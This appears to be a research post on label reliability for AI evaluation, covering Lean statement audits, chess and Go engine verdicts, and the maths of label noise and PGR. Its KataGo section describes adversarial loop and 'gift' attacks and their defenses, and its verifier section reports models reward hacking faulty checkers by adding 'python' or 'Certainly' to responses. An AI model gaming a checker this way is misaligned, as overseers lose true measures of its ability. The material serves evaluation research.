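Automatic tests of translations can reduce how much people have to read. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) presents a test that needs no correct translation for comparison and reports that it did substantially better than language models acting as judges. The paper also warns that uncritical use could spread subtle errors into libraries that people later treat as ground truth. Since Meta's AI reviewers missed so many errors, it seems sensible to use such tests to decide what people read first and to leave the final decision to them.

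A reasonable procedure for a label set has five steps.

1. **Have people write or review each statement before anyone tries to prove it.** The reviewer should be someone other than the author, and should know both the subject and Lean. A set too large for this needs a bigger audit at the end.
2. **Keep the definitions few and small.** Use Mathlib's definitions where they exist, record how many further lines each statement depends on, and leave out problems above a fixed limit.
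3. **Test the definitions and encoders on cases with known answers.**
4. **Spend a little computing time trying to prove each statement and its negation.** Also try to derive a contradiction from the statement's assumptions alone.
5. **Audit a random sample of the finished labels and report the result.**

*AIProver* (2026) gives a model a useful routine for the review in the first step, and a person could follow it equally well. The reviewer goes through the English sentence clause by clause and finds the part of the formal statement that expresses each object, assumption, quantifier and conclusion. The reviewer then goes through the formal statement and looks for anything that is not in the English. According to *AIProver*, this second pass is the one that gets skipped. It would expose the assumption that a prime equals 4. The approved statement can then serve as the challenge file for Comparator.

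The limit on definitions will exclude some interesting problems. Joseph Myers noted in Rute's discussion that Formal Conjectures had more than 4,000 lines of its own supporting files. Myers also pointed out that a new definition needs enough basic theorems to give people confidence that it means what its author intended. Proving those theorems is a form of the testing in the third step. For example, a definition of "prime" should let Lean prove that 2, 3 and 5 are prime and that 1 and 4 are not. Zero, the empty set and division by zero need particular attention because Lean returns a default value for some expressions that a mathematician would call undefined.

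Small cases are also a good way to test encoders. In the Schur problem with two colors, a valid coloring exists for the numbers from 1 to 4 but not for 1 to 5. An encoder that omitted the case where *a* and *b* are equal, as in 1 + 1 = 2, would produce satisfiable formulas up to 8, so running it on the numbers from 1 to 5 would reveal the mistake in a fraction of a second.

*FaithformBench* (2026) shows how to automate much of the fourth step. Its program negates each formal statement, gives both versions to a small proving model, allows two attempts, and sorts the results into proved, refuted and inconclusive. If a problem is supposed to be beyond human experts, a quick proof or disproof is a reason to reread the formal statement, and a contradiction among its assumptions is a reason to reject it. An inconclusive result is little evidence that the statement is correct, because a misstated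 problem can also be hard.

The final audit should sample the labels rather than the original list of statements, because misstated problems are often easier to settle. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 statements are misstated, and that the prover settles all 20 because the misstatements make them easy. If it also settles 10% of the other 980, the experimenter has 118 labels. Of these, 20 (about 17%) are for the wrong question, although only 2% of the original statements were misstated.

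The sample should be random, and the auditors should not know which label each statement received, since a plausible answer might make them read less carefully. If they find no misstatements in 100 labels, the true rate is probably below about 3%, because a higher rate would produce a clean sample less than 5% of the time. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 labels with no misstatements. The published result should give the sample size, the number and type of misstatements, and how many cases the auditors disagreed on. It should also include every formal statement next to its original question, so that readers can extend the audit.

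## Testing an engine's verdicts when there is no certificate

A chess or Go engine reads the same position that the experimenter wants to label, so there is no translation step that could misstate it. But the engine gives no proof of its answer, so the experimenter has to judge the answer by indirect tests.

### What an engine reports

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go engine, has a neural network that takes a position and estimates the best next moves and each player's chance of winning. A search then plays out the promising moves, runs the network on the resulting positions, and revises the estimated chances of winning. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, the engine's creator describes its training as a loop. KataGo plays against itself, using the search to play better than the network would alone, and the network then learns to predict the stronger play.

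Leela Chess Zero (Leela) does much the same for chess. It reports an expected result *q*, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, and a probability *d* of a draw. The chance of winning is (*q* + 1 − *d*)/2. If *q* is 0.2 and *d* is 0.6, the player to move has a 30% chance of winning and a 10% chance of losing. Stockfish uses a faster, less precise evaluation than Leela and searches far more positions.

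These percentages describe uncertainty. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) points out that, with best play, every chess position is a win for White, a win for Black or a draw. Wu makes the same point about KataGo's opening book for 9×9 Go, where an estimate of 70% means that nobody has solved the position. A label that records only the engine's top move omits this uncertainty.

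### Strength is not accuracy

An engine that beats every human makes fewer or less serious mistakes than people do, but it can still make mistakes that its opponents fail to exploit. The Stockfish project reports that version 18 wins four times as many game pairs as it loses against version 17. In a game pair, the engines play the same opening twice and swap colors, so perfect play by both would always split the points. Version 17, which no human could beat, therefore made at least one mistake in every pair it lost.

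Game results also don't show which moves were mistakes. In July 2026 Shin Jinseo, the strongest human Go player, won a match against KataGo 2–1. He received a two-stone handicap and extra time because humans can no longer compete with top engines on even terms (Go Magic, *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo*, 2026). Kang (2026), in the Korean newspaper Electronic Times, reports that the final game lasted 221 moves, so its result is a single piece of information about 221 moves.

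### Comparison with exact answers

The most informative test uses positions whose answers are certain. In chess, these are the endings with few pieces that tablebases cover. The experimenter should turn off the engine's own access to the tables, or the test will measure only whether it can look up an answer. For Go, *Analysing KataGo* (2024) uses endgame puzzles structured so that an exact solver can handle them. KataGo chose better moves with stronger networks but still fell short of perfect play.

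This gives a real error rate, but only for endings. An engine's accuracy can fall sharply in unfamiliar positions. Wu tried KataGo on a famous whole-board problem from the early 1700s, in which one player has a huge string of stones that looks easy to capture but isn't. A network trained on normal games was "basically hopeless" at it. After about half a week of training on that one position, the engine began to find moves missing from the human analyses that Wu had seen.

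### Longer search

If an engine changes its verdict when it searches longer, at least one of the verdicts was wrong. But a stable verdict may only mean that the engine keeps searching in the same places. In *Chess AI* (2021), the engine Leela failed to find a forced checkmate after searching 60 million positions, 92.5% of which followed from a single first move. The search relied on Leela's network to choose which moves to explore, and the network had rated that move the most promising.

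Longer search is best at catching mistakes that show up within a few moves. It is still worth running the engine longer on a sample of positions, because this takes little compute and shows how many labels would change.

### Playing the position out

The experimenter can also have the engine play itself repeatedly from the position and count the results. This tests whether the estimated advantage turns into wins, but it takes many games. *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look* (2026) includes a study with 30 games in each of 60 conditions. With 30 games and no draws, one side could easily score anywhere from about 32% to 68% of the points from an even position. The paper also finds that results depend on how strong the engines are.

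More games would reduce the noise but would not correct errors that both copies of the engine share. If both miss a threat, neither will carry it out, and the results will confirm the mistaken estimate.

Results from human games don't show whether an engine's verdict is correct either. *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal* (2026) finds positions that an engine rates as equal but in which one side reliably does better in human play. The engine may well be right, since a drawn position can be much easier for one side to play.

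### Consistency tests

For *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr compared an engine's estimates for pairs of chess positions that must have the same value. They used four tests:

- **Rotation and reflection.** Without pawns or castling, turning the board changes nothing.
- **Color swap.** Giving White's position to Black and Black's to White changes nothing, provided the player to move also changes.
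- **Forced move.** If a player has only one legal move, playing it cannot change the value.
- **Recommended move.** Playing the engine's own best move should barely change its estimate.

The first test used 200,000 generated positions with eight pieces. Each of the others used 400,000 middlegame positions from master games. Leela searched 400 positions per estimate, enough for superhuman play. The table shows how often its two estimates differed by more than a given amount on the scale from −1 to 1.

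| Test | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation and reflection | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced move | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Color swap | 0.4% | 0.01% | Under 0.01% |

Large failures were rare. In one master game, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to 0% because the move let White force mate.

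Searching eight times as many positions reduced failures of the recommended-move test by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. The researchers also used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly altered and recombined the positions with the worst inconsistencies. It found up to nine times as many large failures as random sampling, but fewer small ones. A low failure rate on random positions is therefore a poor guide to what a deliberate search for failures could find.

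Stockfish failed more often than Leela. Its estimates differed by more than 0.25 in 4.7% of the color-swap tests, compared with 0.01% for Leela. This comparison exaggerates Stockfish's inconsistency, because its conversion from scores to probabilities reaches 100% well before it has found a forced mate. An older, handcrafted evaluation did better on most tests when it searched about 50 times as many positions, but not when both versions searched equally far, so the extra search probably mattered more than the evaluation. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) describes another study that found Stockfish much more consistent with deeper searches and positions from real games, so a failure rate is only meaningful together with the engine's settings.

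An engine can be consistently wrong, so these tests give a minimum error rate but no maximum. They also don't show which estimate in an inconsistent pair is wrong.

### How KataGo lost to a weak player

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to beat KataGo, which had been in wide use since 2019. The program played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It planned ahead by running KataGo's network to predict the replies, but had no access to the network's weights.

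The first attack tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. This worked only when KataGo searched little or not at all, and a simple rule about passing stopped it. The researchers added that rule and trained a new attacker, which found a much deeper fault.

In the new attack, KataGo builds a chain of stones that loops back on itself around some of the attacker's stones. The attacker then surrounds the loop and captures it. KataGo could usually have saved the loop but doesn't treat it as in danger. For most of the game, it typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

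The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, where a visit is one step of the search. It still won 72% of 50 games at ten million visits, which would take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware. Yet the attacker was a poor Go player and lost to human amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from its games and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without a computer's help. The expert also won after giving the bot nine extra stones, enough for a human professional to beat practically anyone.

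An experimenter who used KataGo to label these positions would have recorded wrong answers with over 99% confidence, so discarding the engine's uncertain verdicts would not have removed them. Most of the tests above would probably have missed the fault too. Endgame puzzles don't contain such loops, self-play rarely produces them, and a search of ten million visits often failed to reveal the fault. A recommended-move test would catch the sudden collapse only if the test set included a position where it occurs.

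### Attempts to repair it

From December 2022, Wu started a small share of KataGo's training games from positions with these loops. The original attack soon stopped working. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested whether this defense and two others would hold against newly trained attackers. The table gives the results for KataGo networks, including one from the earlier study by Wang and colleagues.

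| KataGo network | New attack | Visits per move by KataGo | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023, with loop positions in training | Modified loop | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023, with more such training | Modified loop | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024, with the newest attacks added | Larger loop | 65,536 | 56% |
| Separate network after nine rounds of attack and defense | Loop around a small group | 65,536 | 42% |

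In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then cannot recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier board position. A KataGo developer, commenting on *Beyond the Board*, found that the network's output did not account for this rule in these positions. The mistake unfolds in two or three moves, so a longer search corrects it more easily than it corrects the errors involving loops.

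Search also helps against some of the loops. According to *Iterated adversarial training*, another attack on the network from the last row won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096.

Tseng and colleagues also tried replacing KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from neighboring points and so might have trouble recognizing a large loop as a whole. They trained an engine with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly, but loop attacks beat it too. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports that a mixture of the two designs partly fixed the problem, substantially reducing the attacker's success.

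Wu, KataGo's developer, blames the training data. Loops are rare in self-play, and they vary enormously in size, in what they surround and in which other groups are involved. Each attacker finds one or two varieties that work and doesn't search for others. In an interview Go Magic published in March 2026, Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to misjudge, but that the underlying problem is "still unsolved".

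The partial repair improves the labels, since most positions of this kind should now get the right answer. But the remaining errors are harder to find, and nobody can list the positions to leave out.

### When engines agree

A second engine, like a second kernel, cannot catch errors it shares with the first. The loop attack exploits one such error. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that the attack works on ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai, Golaxy and FineArt as well as KataGo. Several of these engines could give the same wrong verdict on a position, much as five MaxSAT solvers gave the same wrong optimum.

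An early test made the engines look more independent than they are. Wang and colleagues trained a program only against KataGo, and it won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. But people who understood the program's strategy could use it to beat both engines. The program had probably learned sequences of moves that depended on KataGo's usual replies, and the other engines disrupted them without detecting the threat.

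Comparing engines that use different search methods can expose tactical oversights. *Impartial Games* (2022) describes a game against Stockfish in which Leela missed a forced mate in five. Leela's search concentrates on moves that its network rates highly, while the more exhaustive search in conventional engines would normally find such a mate almost at once.

Comparing two engines' verdicts is less useful in quiet positions, where neither search reaches a definite result and both engines rely on what their networks have learned. The Stockfish project trains its networks on more than 100 billion positions with evaluations from Leela's project, so Stockfish may have learned some of Leela's mistakes. I would use disagreement to find doubtful labels and give agreement much less weight. Removing every disputed position also has a drawback, because the remaining test set will probably be easier.

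### When engine labels are good enough

Stockfish plays better than any human even on old hardware, so a researcher can use it to label millions of positions with little compute. Engine labels cover whole games, including the ordinary middlegames for which no certificate exists. They are also graded, so a test can distinguish a slightly inferior move from a losing one. A tablebase, by contrast, gives two drawing moves the same value even if one is far harder to follow up correctly.

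*Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024) measures how much players' moves lower their chances of winning, as estimated by Leela searching 1,500 positions, with an estimated rating of about 3,050. Some errors in these estimates can be acceptable because the measure is an average over many moves.

Engine labels are often accurate enough to show which of two training methods works better. Suppose one method scores ten percentage points higher than the other on ordinary positions. To reverse the true order, the engine would have to mislabel more than 5% of the positions, and nearly all of those errors would have to favor the same method. The experimenter can judge this unlikely without knowing the exact error rate. For the same reason, a large improvement after training should be real, unless the training taught the model to copy the engine.

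That condition fails when one of the methods learns from the engine's labels, or from those of another engine that makes the same mistakes. That method then gets credit for reproducing the mistakes, and a method that avoids them loses points. Using a longer search for the test labels than for the training labels reduces the problem but leaves any mistakes that both searches make.

Small differences in agreement near 100% are also unreliable evidence of which model is better. A model that agrees with the engine on 99% of positions may be a better player than one that agrees on 99.5%. Engine labels also cannot show that a model never makes a certain kind of mistake, because the engine may make it too. The risk from engine errors grows if the experimenter selects positions by searching for surprising results, since such a search also tends to find positions the engine gets wrong.

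The hardest case is when the student may have become better than the engine. The test marks the student wrong whenever the student finds the right move and the engine doesn't.

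## Calculating what wrong and missing labels do to a result

A 4% rate of wrong labels can leave an experiment's main result unchanged or reduce it by almost a third, depending on whether the models repeat the label source's mistakes. Missing labels can distort a result just as badly, even if all the available labels are correct.

### Label errors unrelated to the model's errors

Suppose that every answer is yes or no, that a share *e* of the labels is wrong, and that the model's true accuracy is *a*. Suppose also that the model is as accurate on the mislabeled problems as on the others, which is what it means here for the two kinds of error to be independent. The model then scores a point in two cases:

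- The model and the label are both right, on a share *a*(1 − *e*) of the problems.
- The model and the label are both wrong, on a share (1 − *a*)*e*. With only two possible answers, two wrong answers always match.

Adding the two shares and collecting terms gives

measured accuracy = *e* + (1 − 2*e*) × true accuracy.

If 4% of the labels are wrong, a model that is right 90% of the time scores 0.04 + 0.92 × 0.90, or 86.8%. A model that guesses still scores 50%. *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (2015) says that symmetric errors of this kind only rescale and shift the usual count of mistakes. An experimenter who knows the fraction of wrong labels, *e*, can therefore recover the true accuracy by subtracting *e* from the measured accuracy and dividing by 1 − 2*e*.

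Measured accuracy is still a linear function of true accuracy when the grader's error rates differ for right and wrong answers. Suppose a grader accepts right answers with probability *s* and wrong ones with probability *α*. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows that the measured accuracy is then *α* + (*s* − *α*) times the true accuracy. Setting *s* to 1 − *e* and *α* to *e* gives the formula above.

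Independent label errors at rate *e* don't change which of two models scores higher on average, but they multiply the gap between them by 1 − 2*e*. At a 4% error rate, the experimenter needs roughly 18% more problems to detect the same difference. Every model is scored against the same wrong labels, so much of their effect cancels when two models are compared. *BigO(Bench)* (2025) tested this by corrupting 15% of the labels in a coding benchmark. Assuming a separate set of random errors for each model overstated the random variation in the gap between two models by a factor of 1.8 to 3.0.

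All this depends on the errors being spread evenly. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) proves that the guarantee holds for every pair of models and every dataset only if the error rate is the same on all problems and no wrong answer is more likely than another. Errors from solver bugs and engine blind spots are unlikely to meet that condition.

### Why independent errors cancel from PGR

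Written as a formula, performance gap recovered is

PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak),

where each word stands for that model's accuracy. If label errors are independent of all three models' errors, every accuracy becomes *e* + (1 − 2*e*) times its true value. Subtracting one from another removes the *e*:

- measured student − measured weak = (1 − 2*e*) × (student − weak)
- measured ceiling − measured weak = (1 − 2*e*) × (ceiling − weak)

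Dividing the first line by the second also removes the factor 1 − 2*e*, so the measured PGR equals the true PGR. This holds for any error rate below one half, and for a lopsided grader if its *s* and *α* are the same for all three models.

The cancellation holds on average, but chance can still change PGR a lot when the weak model and the ceiling have similar accuracy. In one comparison in *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024), the weak model solved 11.6% of a set of school mathematics problems and the ceiling solved 12.6%. With that gap, a change of 0.1 percentage points in the student's accuracy changes PGR by 0.1. On another benchmark the weak model beat the ceiling, 89.4% to 89.1%, which makes PGR meaningless. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) mostly reports plain accuracy because its researchers learned little from differences in PGR between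 weak models. It seems best to publish all three accuracies with any PGR.

### When the ceiling copies wrong labels

The ceiling model is most likely to break the independence assumption, because the experimenter usually trains it on labels from the same source that supplies the test labels. If the source makes the same mistake repeatedly, the ceiling model can learn it.

Suppose 4% of the labels are wrong. The weak model's true accuracy is 0.70 and the student's is 0.80, both independent of the label errors. The ceiling model gives the right answer on 90% of the correctly labeled problems and copies every wrong label.

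1. The weak model's measured accuracy is 0.04 + 0.92 × 0.70 = 0.684.
2. The student's is 0.04 + 0.92 × 0.80 = 0.776.
3. The ceiling is right on 0.96 × 0.90 = 0.864 of all problems. It gets none of the mislabeled ones right, so this is its true accuracy.
4. The ceiling also gets credit for the 4% of problems on which it copied a wrong label, so its measured accuracy is 0.864 + 0.04 = 0.904.

| | Weak | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
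|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.700 | 0.800 | 0.864 | 0.100 / 0.164 = 0.61 |
| Measured | 0.684 | 0.776 | 0.904 | 0.092 / 0.220 = 0.42 |

The experimenter would report that the student closed 42% of the gap when it had closed 61%.

The 0.61 is calculated against a ceiling that the wrong training labels made worse than it could have been. If a ceiling trained on correct labels would be right on 90% of all problems, the PGR against it would be 0.10 / 0.20, or 0.50. The measured figure is too low on either definition.

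A student can also learn the source's mistakes, for example if its weak supervisor is a shallow search by the engine that supplies the test labels. Suppose the student's true accuracy is still 0.80 but its errors include all the mislabeled problems. Its measured accuracy rises to 0.84 and the measured PGR becomes 0.156 / 0.220, or 0.71, so copied errors don't necessarily make a method look worse.

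Large models do copy label errors in practice. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) compared 34 image classifiers on the test images whose labels people had corrected. NASNet, a large network, ranked first on these images when scored against the original wrong labels and 29th when scored against the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a much smaller network, went from last to first. The rankings barely changed on the full test set because these images were a small part of it.

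*False Confidence* (2026) measured the effect on a model that outlines neck vertebrae in medical images. The model's predictions scored 0.897 out of 1 against experts' outlines. The same predictions scored 0.973 against outlines drawn by a second model that had learned from some of the same expert labels.

If nobody knows how far the errors overlap, the experimenter can still calculate a best and a worst case, as *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (2025) does for diagnostic models. A wrong label changes the score on only one problem, so a model's measured accuracy can't differ from its true accuracy by more than *e*. PGR is more sensitive to wrong labels. If the true PGR is 0.50 and the gap between the weak model and the ceiling is 20 percentage points, the measured PGR could be anything from 0.10 to 0.90 when 4% of the labels are wrong. With 0.1% wrong,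 it must lie between 0.49 and 0.51.

### A model better than its labels

If a fraction *e* of the labels are wrong, a perfect model loses a point on each mislabeled problem and scores 1 − *e*, while a model that reproduces the source's answers, mistakes included, scores 1. With 4% of the labels wrong, the perfect model gets 96% and the model that copies the source gets 100%. A test scored only against these labels therefore cannot show that a model has become better than their source.

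This has happened on tests that people can still check. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the benchmark's very hard mathematics problems. The following month it corrected 135 problems and removed 12, according to the changelog of its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes a similar check of MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, in which Liang Yue and Eric Vance ran 12 models on 5,406 questions. Of 69 disputed answers in the key, 63 were wrong, and the answer the models shared was right in 61 cases.

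In both cases, somebody could work out the right answer once there was a reason to look. Beyond human level, when the model disagrees with a bare verdict, nobody may be able to work out which is right. But if the model can supply a certificate for its answer, a checker can confirm that the answer is correct.

Selecting the problems that a strong model appears to fail raises the share of wrong labels. Suppose 1% of the labels are wrong and the model is right 95% of the time, independently. The model then answers 4.95% of the problems incorrectly and is marked wrong on another 0.95% because the label is wrong, so mislabeled problems make up 16% of its apparent failures. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) documents the same concentration of label errors in vision benchmarks whose makers selected images that models had failed on.

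### When a rare fault dominates

So far the error rate has been fixed, but it can change when a model makes many attempts and keeps whatever a checker accepts. Let *p* be the share of attempts that are right, *T* the chance that the checker accepts a right one, and *F* the chance that it accepts a wrong one. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) gives the share of accepted answers that are right as

*pT* / (*pT* + (1 − *p*)*F*).

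Suppose a checker accepts every right answer and one wrong answer in a million. If a tenth of the attempts are right, more than 99.999% of the accepted answers are right. That share falls to half if one attempt in a million is right, and to about 1% if one in a hundred million is. The same error rate is therefore negligible on easy problems but makes nearly all the accepted answers wrong on the hardest ones.

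*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) points out that sampling again doesn't lower the chance of a false acceptance, so false acceptances limit accuracy however much computing is used. In the paper's tests on programming problems, the best number of attempts was often below 10 when wrong answers were penalized.

Training is more dangerous than resampling because it can raise *F*. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The researchers could compute the right answers, so they could plant faults in the checker and still measure true accuracy. Random mistakes by the checker mainly slowed training. But when the checker accepted any response containing the word "python", the model learned to write code-like text followed by an arbitrary number. *Checking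 the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, gives the final accuracy as 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a faultless checker. When the checker instead accepted any response containing "Certainly", the model mostly put that word in front of sound reasoning, and accuracy stalled at 64.3%.

The initial error rate predicted these outcomes poorly. In another experiment by Egashira and colleagues, the checker accepted answers that were merely close to the right one. Halving the accepted range so that it lay entirely above or below the right answer reduced the initial errors but made the final model worse. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) reports that two repairs that removed the same number of errors from a checker led to true accuracies up to 38 percentage points apart.

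False rejections did much less harm. In an extreme test, the checker rejected every correct answer written in English. One model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved almost as usual. If experimenters must choose, they should therefore prefer a checker that wrongly rejects answers to one that wrongly accepts them, at least for training.

Gupta and Joshi show that random errors scale the training signal by 1 minus the sum of the two error rates, which is again 1 − 2*e* when the rates are equal. In an experiment they cite, a model trained with the rewards flipped on 40% of the questions still scored 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% without the flips. But the formula doesn't guarantee that training will succeed, since another model collapsed with 30% flipped.

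The training log can't show whether the checker has accepted wrong answers. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove this in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* by comparing two worlds with the same checker, one in which every accepted answer is right and another in which some are wrong. The checker gives the same rewards in both, so training proceeds identically and leaves the same records. Finding the errors therefore takes outside information about which accepted answers are right.

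Occasionally using a better checker can supply that information. Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty checker with a perfect one every tenth step, which removed most of the damage in the runs that would have stalled. To prevent a collapse, they had to do this every second step.

### How many labels to check

Suppose an auditor checks *n* labels at random and finds no errors. If the true error rate were *r*, the chance of finding none would be (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *r* gives about 3/*n*, because ln 0.05 is close to −3. The true rate is therefore below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, a result statisticians call the rule of three. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, describe it as very accurate for large *n*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not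 yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication.

To show that fewer than 0.1% of the labels are wrong, the auditor needs 3,000 checks without an error. One error raises the upper limit from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so the auditor would then need about 4,700 checks for the same claim.

The limit applies to the average over the whole set. If the hardest problems make up 5% of the set, a random sample of 3,000 contains about 150 of them, and finding no errors limits their error rate only to 2%. The auditor can sample hard problems more heavily and then give each one less weight in the overall estimate. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) explains that such estimates are valid as long as the researcher knows each item's chance of selection.

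An audit needs the right answer to every problem in the sample. With certificates, a second checker can establish it even for problems that no human can solve. GRAT's developers measured an average of 11 minutes per proof, so checking 3,000 proofs of unsatisfiability would take about 550 hours on one machine. The work needs no expert and can run in parallel, so the experimenter may as well recheck every label. A clean result still bounds only the rate of errors that the second checker would catch, which excludes faults common to both checkers.

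An auditor usually has nothing to compare bare verdicts with. Nobody can draw 3,000 random middlegame positions and look up the best moves, because tablebases cover only endings. A second engine may share the first one's mistakes. An engine's verdicts on some class of positions may well have an error rate of 0.1%, but there is usually no way to show it.

People need to audit the statements separately for misstatements. They can often judge whether a formal statement matches its question even if they can't solve it. At ten minutes each, 3,000 statements would take 500 hours of expert time. A sample of 300 is more realistic and would bound the error rate at about 1%. For translated problems, this audit will therefore probably set the bound on the total error rate, however good the checker is. Problems that are formulas to begin with don't need this audit.

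Neither audit covers a model that is still learning from the checker. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) warns that a checker with no false acceptances in a sample may still have some on other outputs. A fault that affects one ordinary answer in 100,000 will probably escape 3,000 checks, but a model that finds it can use it every time. The auditor should draw a new sample from the trained model's accepted answers.

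### What certificates cost in coverage

Coverage is the share of test problems for which the experimenter has a label. A problem goes unlabeled if the solver runs out of time, nobody finds a proof, or the checker can't finish reading the proof. In the 2025 pseudo-Boolean contest, requiring certificates reduced coverage by 4 to 5 percentage points, while the difficulty of the problems reduced it by 19 to 35.

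In open mathematics, coverage can be close to zero. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) gave five AI systems 68 unsolved problems to prove or disprove in Lean, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra settled 3% of them and the other systems settled none. This test of the systems' ability to find proofs has no missing data, because an unresolved problem counts as a failure. But a test of whether a model can predict which conjectures are true would have had almost no labels.

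An unproved statement may still be true, so recording it as false can introduce a wrong label. Suppose a test contains 600 true statements and 400 false ones, and the prover finds proofs for 420 of the true ones. If the experimenter labels everything else false, 180 of the 580 "false" labels (31%) are wrong. A perfect model would then score only 82%, and all of its apparent errors would be on true statements that are hard to prove.

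Leaving those problems unlabeled avoids wrong labels but changes which problems remain. In the following example, every label is correct. The test has 1,000 yes-or-no problems in three groups, and coverage falls from the easiest group to the hardest.

| | Moderate | Hard | Hardest | All problems | Labeled problems only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems | 400 | 300 | 300 | 1,000 | 620 |
| Coverage | 95% | 60% | 20% | 62% | 100% |
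| Weak model's accuracy | 70% | 55% | 50% | 59.5% | 63.7% |
| Student's accuracy | 90% | 70% | 50% | 72.0% | 80.3% |
| Ceiling's accuracy | 95% | 90% | 85% | 90.5% | 92.6% |

The student does well on the moderate problems but only guesses on the hardest, so it fails to generalize to the problems the experiment was meant to test. Its PGR is 12.5 / 31.0, or 0.40, over all 1,000 problems, and 103 / 179 (counting right answers), or 0.58, over the labeled ones. The missing labels inflated the student's accuracy by 8 percentage points and its PGR by almost half.

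The result would probably be worse with real data, because the example assumes that labeled and unlabeled problems in the same group are equally hard. Checkers can have a similar bias. Gupta and Joshi cite a language-model grader that, without reference answers, rejected 49.0% of correct responses on the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% on the easiest.

### Dealing with unlabeled problems

The simplest remedy is to report accuracy separately for each level of difficulty, using a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on whether the solver finished, such as the size of the formula. In the example, this reveals the student's failure on the hardest group. Weighting the three accuracies by 400, 300 and 300 brings the overall figure back to 72%. But the estimate for the hardest group is based on only 60 labels, so it could easily be off by 10 percentage points.

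The experimenter can also give the solver far more time on a random sample of the unlabeled problems. Suppose the sample contains 50 of the 380, a long run settles all of them, and the student is right on 29. Applying that 58% to all 380 adds about 220 right answers to the 498 already counted, for an estimated overall accuracy of 72%. If some of the 50 stay unsolved, the estimate has a gap again, though a much smaller one.

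Even without more labels, it is possible to put bounds on a result. The student was right on 498 labeled problems, so its accuracy over all 1,000 lies between 49.8% (if it is wrong on every unlabeled problem) and 87.8% (if it is right on every one). That range is too wide to be much use. Comparing two models gives tighter bounds, because problems on which they give the same answer don't change the gap between them, whatever the right answer is. If the student and the weak model disagree on 100 of the unlabeled problems, the student's lead of 103 right answers could shrink to 3 or grow to 203, so it stays ahead in every case.

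The experimenter can keep an answer without a certificate as a provisional label and publish the score with and without such labels. If the two scores lead to the same conclusion, the missing certificates don't affect it. If they lead to different conclusions, the provisional labels may be wrong, or those problems may be harder than the certified ones. A longer proof search on a sample of those problems should help to tell which.

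Another option is to build problems whose answers are known from the start. To make a satisfiable formula, the experimenter picks a hidden assignment and generates random clauses, discarding any that the assignment makes false. To make an unsatisfiable one, they can start from a contradiction with a known proof, such as seating ten guests on nine chairs with one guest per chair, and disguise it by renaming and adding variables. Every problem then has a label, however long a solver would take to solve it.

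Constructed problems can contain clues to their hidden solutions, though. With three variables per clause, there are eight ways to choose which of them to negate, and the hidden assignment rules out one. Across the seven that remain, each variable's literal agrees with the assignment in four and disagrees in three. Over many clauses, a model could recover much of the assignment by counting how often each variable appears negated. It would score well on problems that look far beyond human ability without doing the reasoning.

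The selection of labeled problems can also give away answers. For large formulas, solvers may find satisfying assignments more often than they finish proofs that none exists. If so, most of the hardest labeled problems will have the answer "satisfiable", and a model could guess the answer from difficulty alone. Wen and colleagues guarded against this in their coding test by balancing true and false labels at every level of difficulty. An experimenter can do the same with formulas, though this means discarding some good labels. The experimenter can also train a very simple model on features such as formula length to check whether they still predict the answer.

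## What experiments with certified labels have shown

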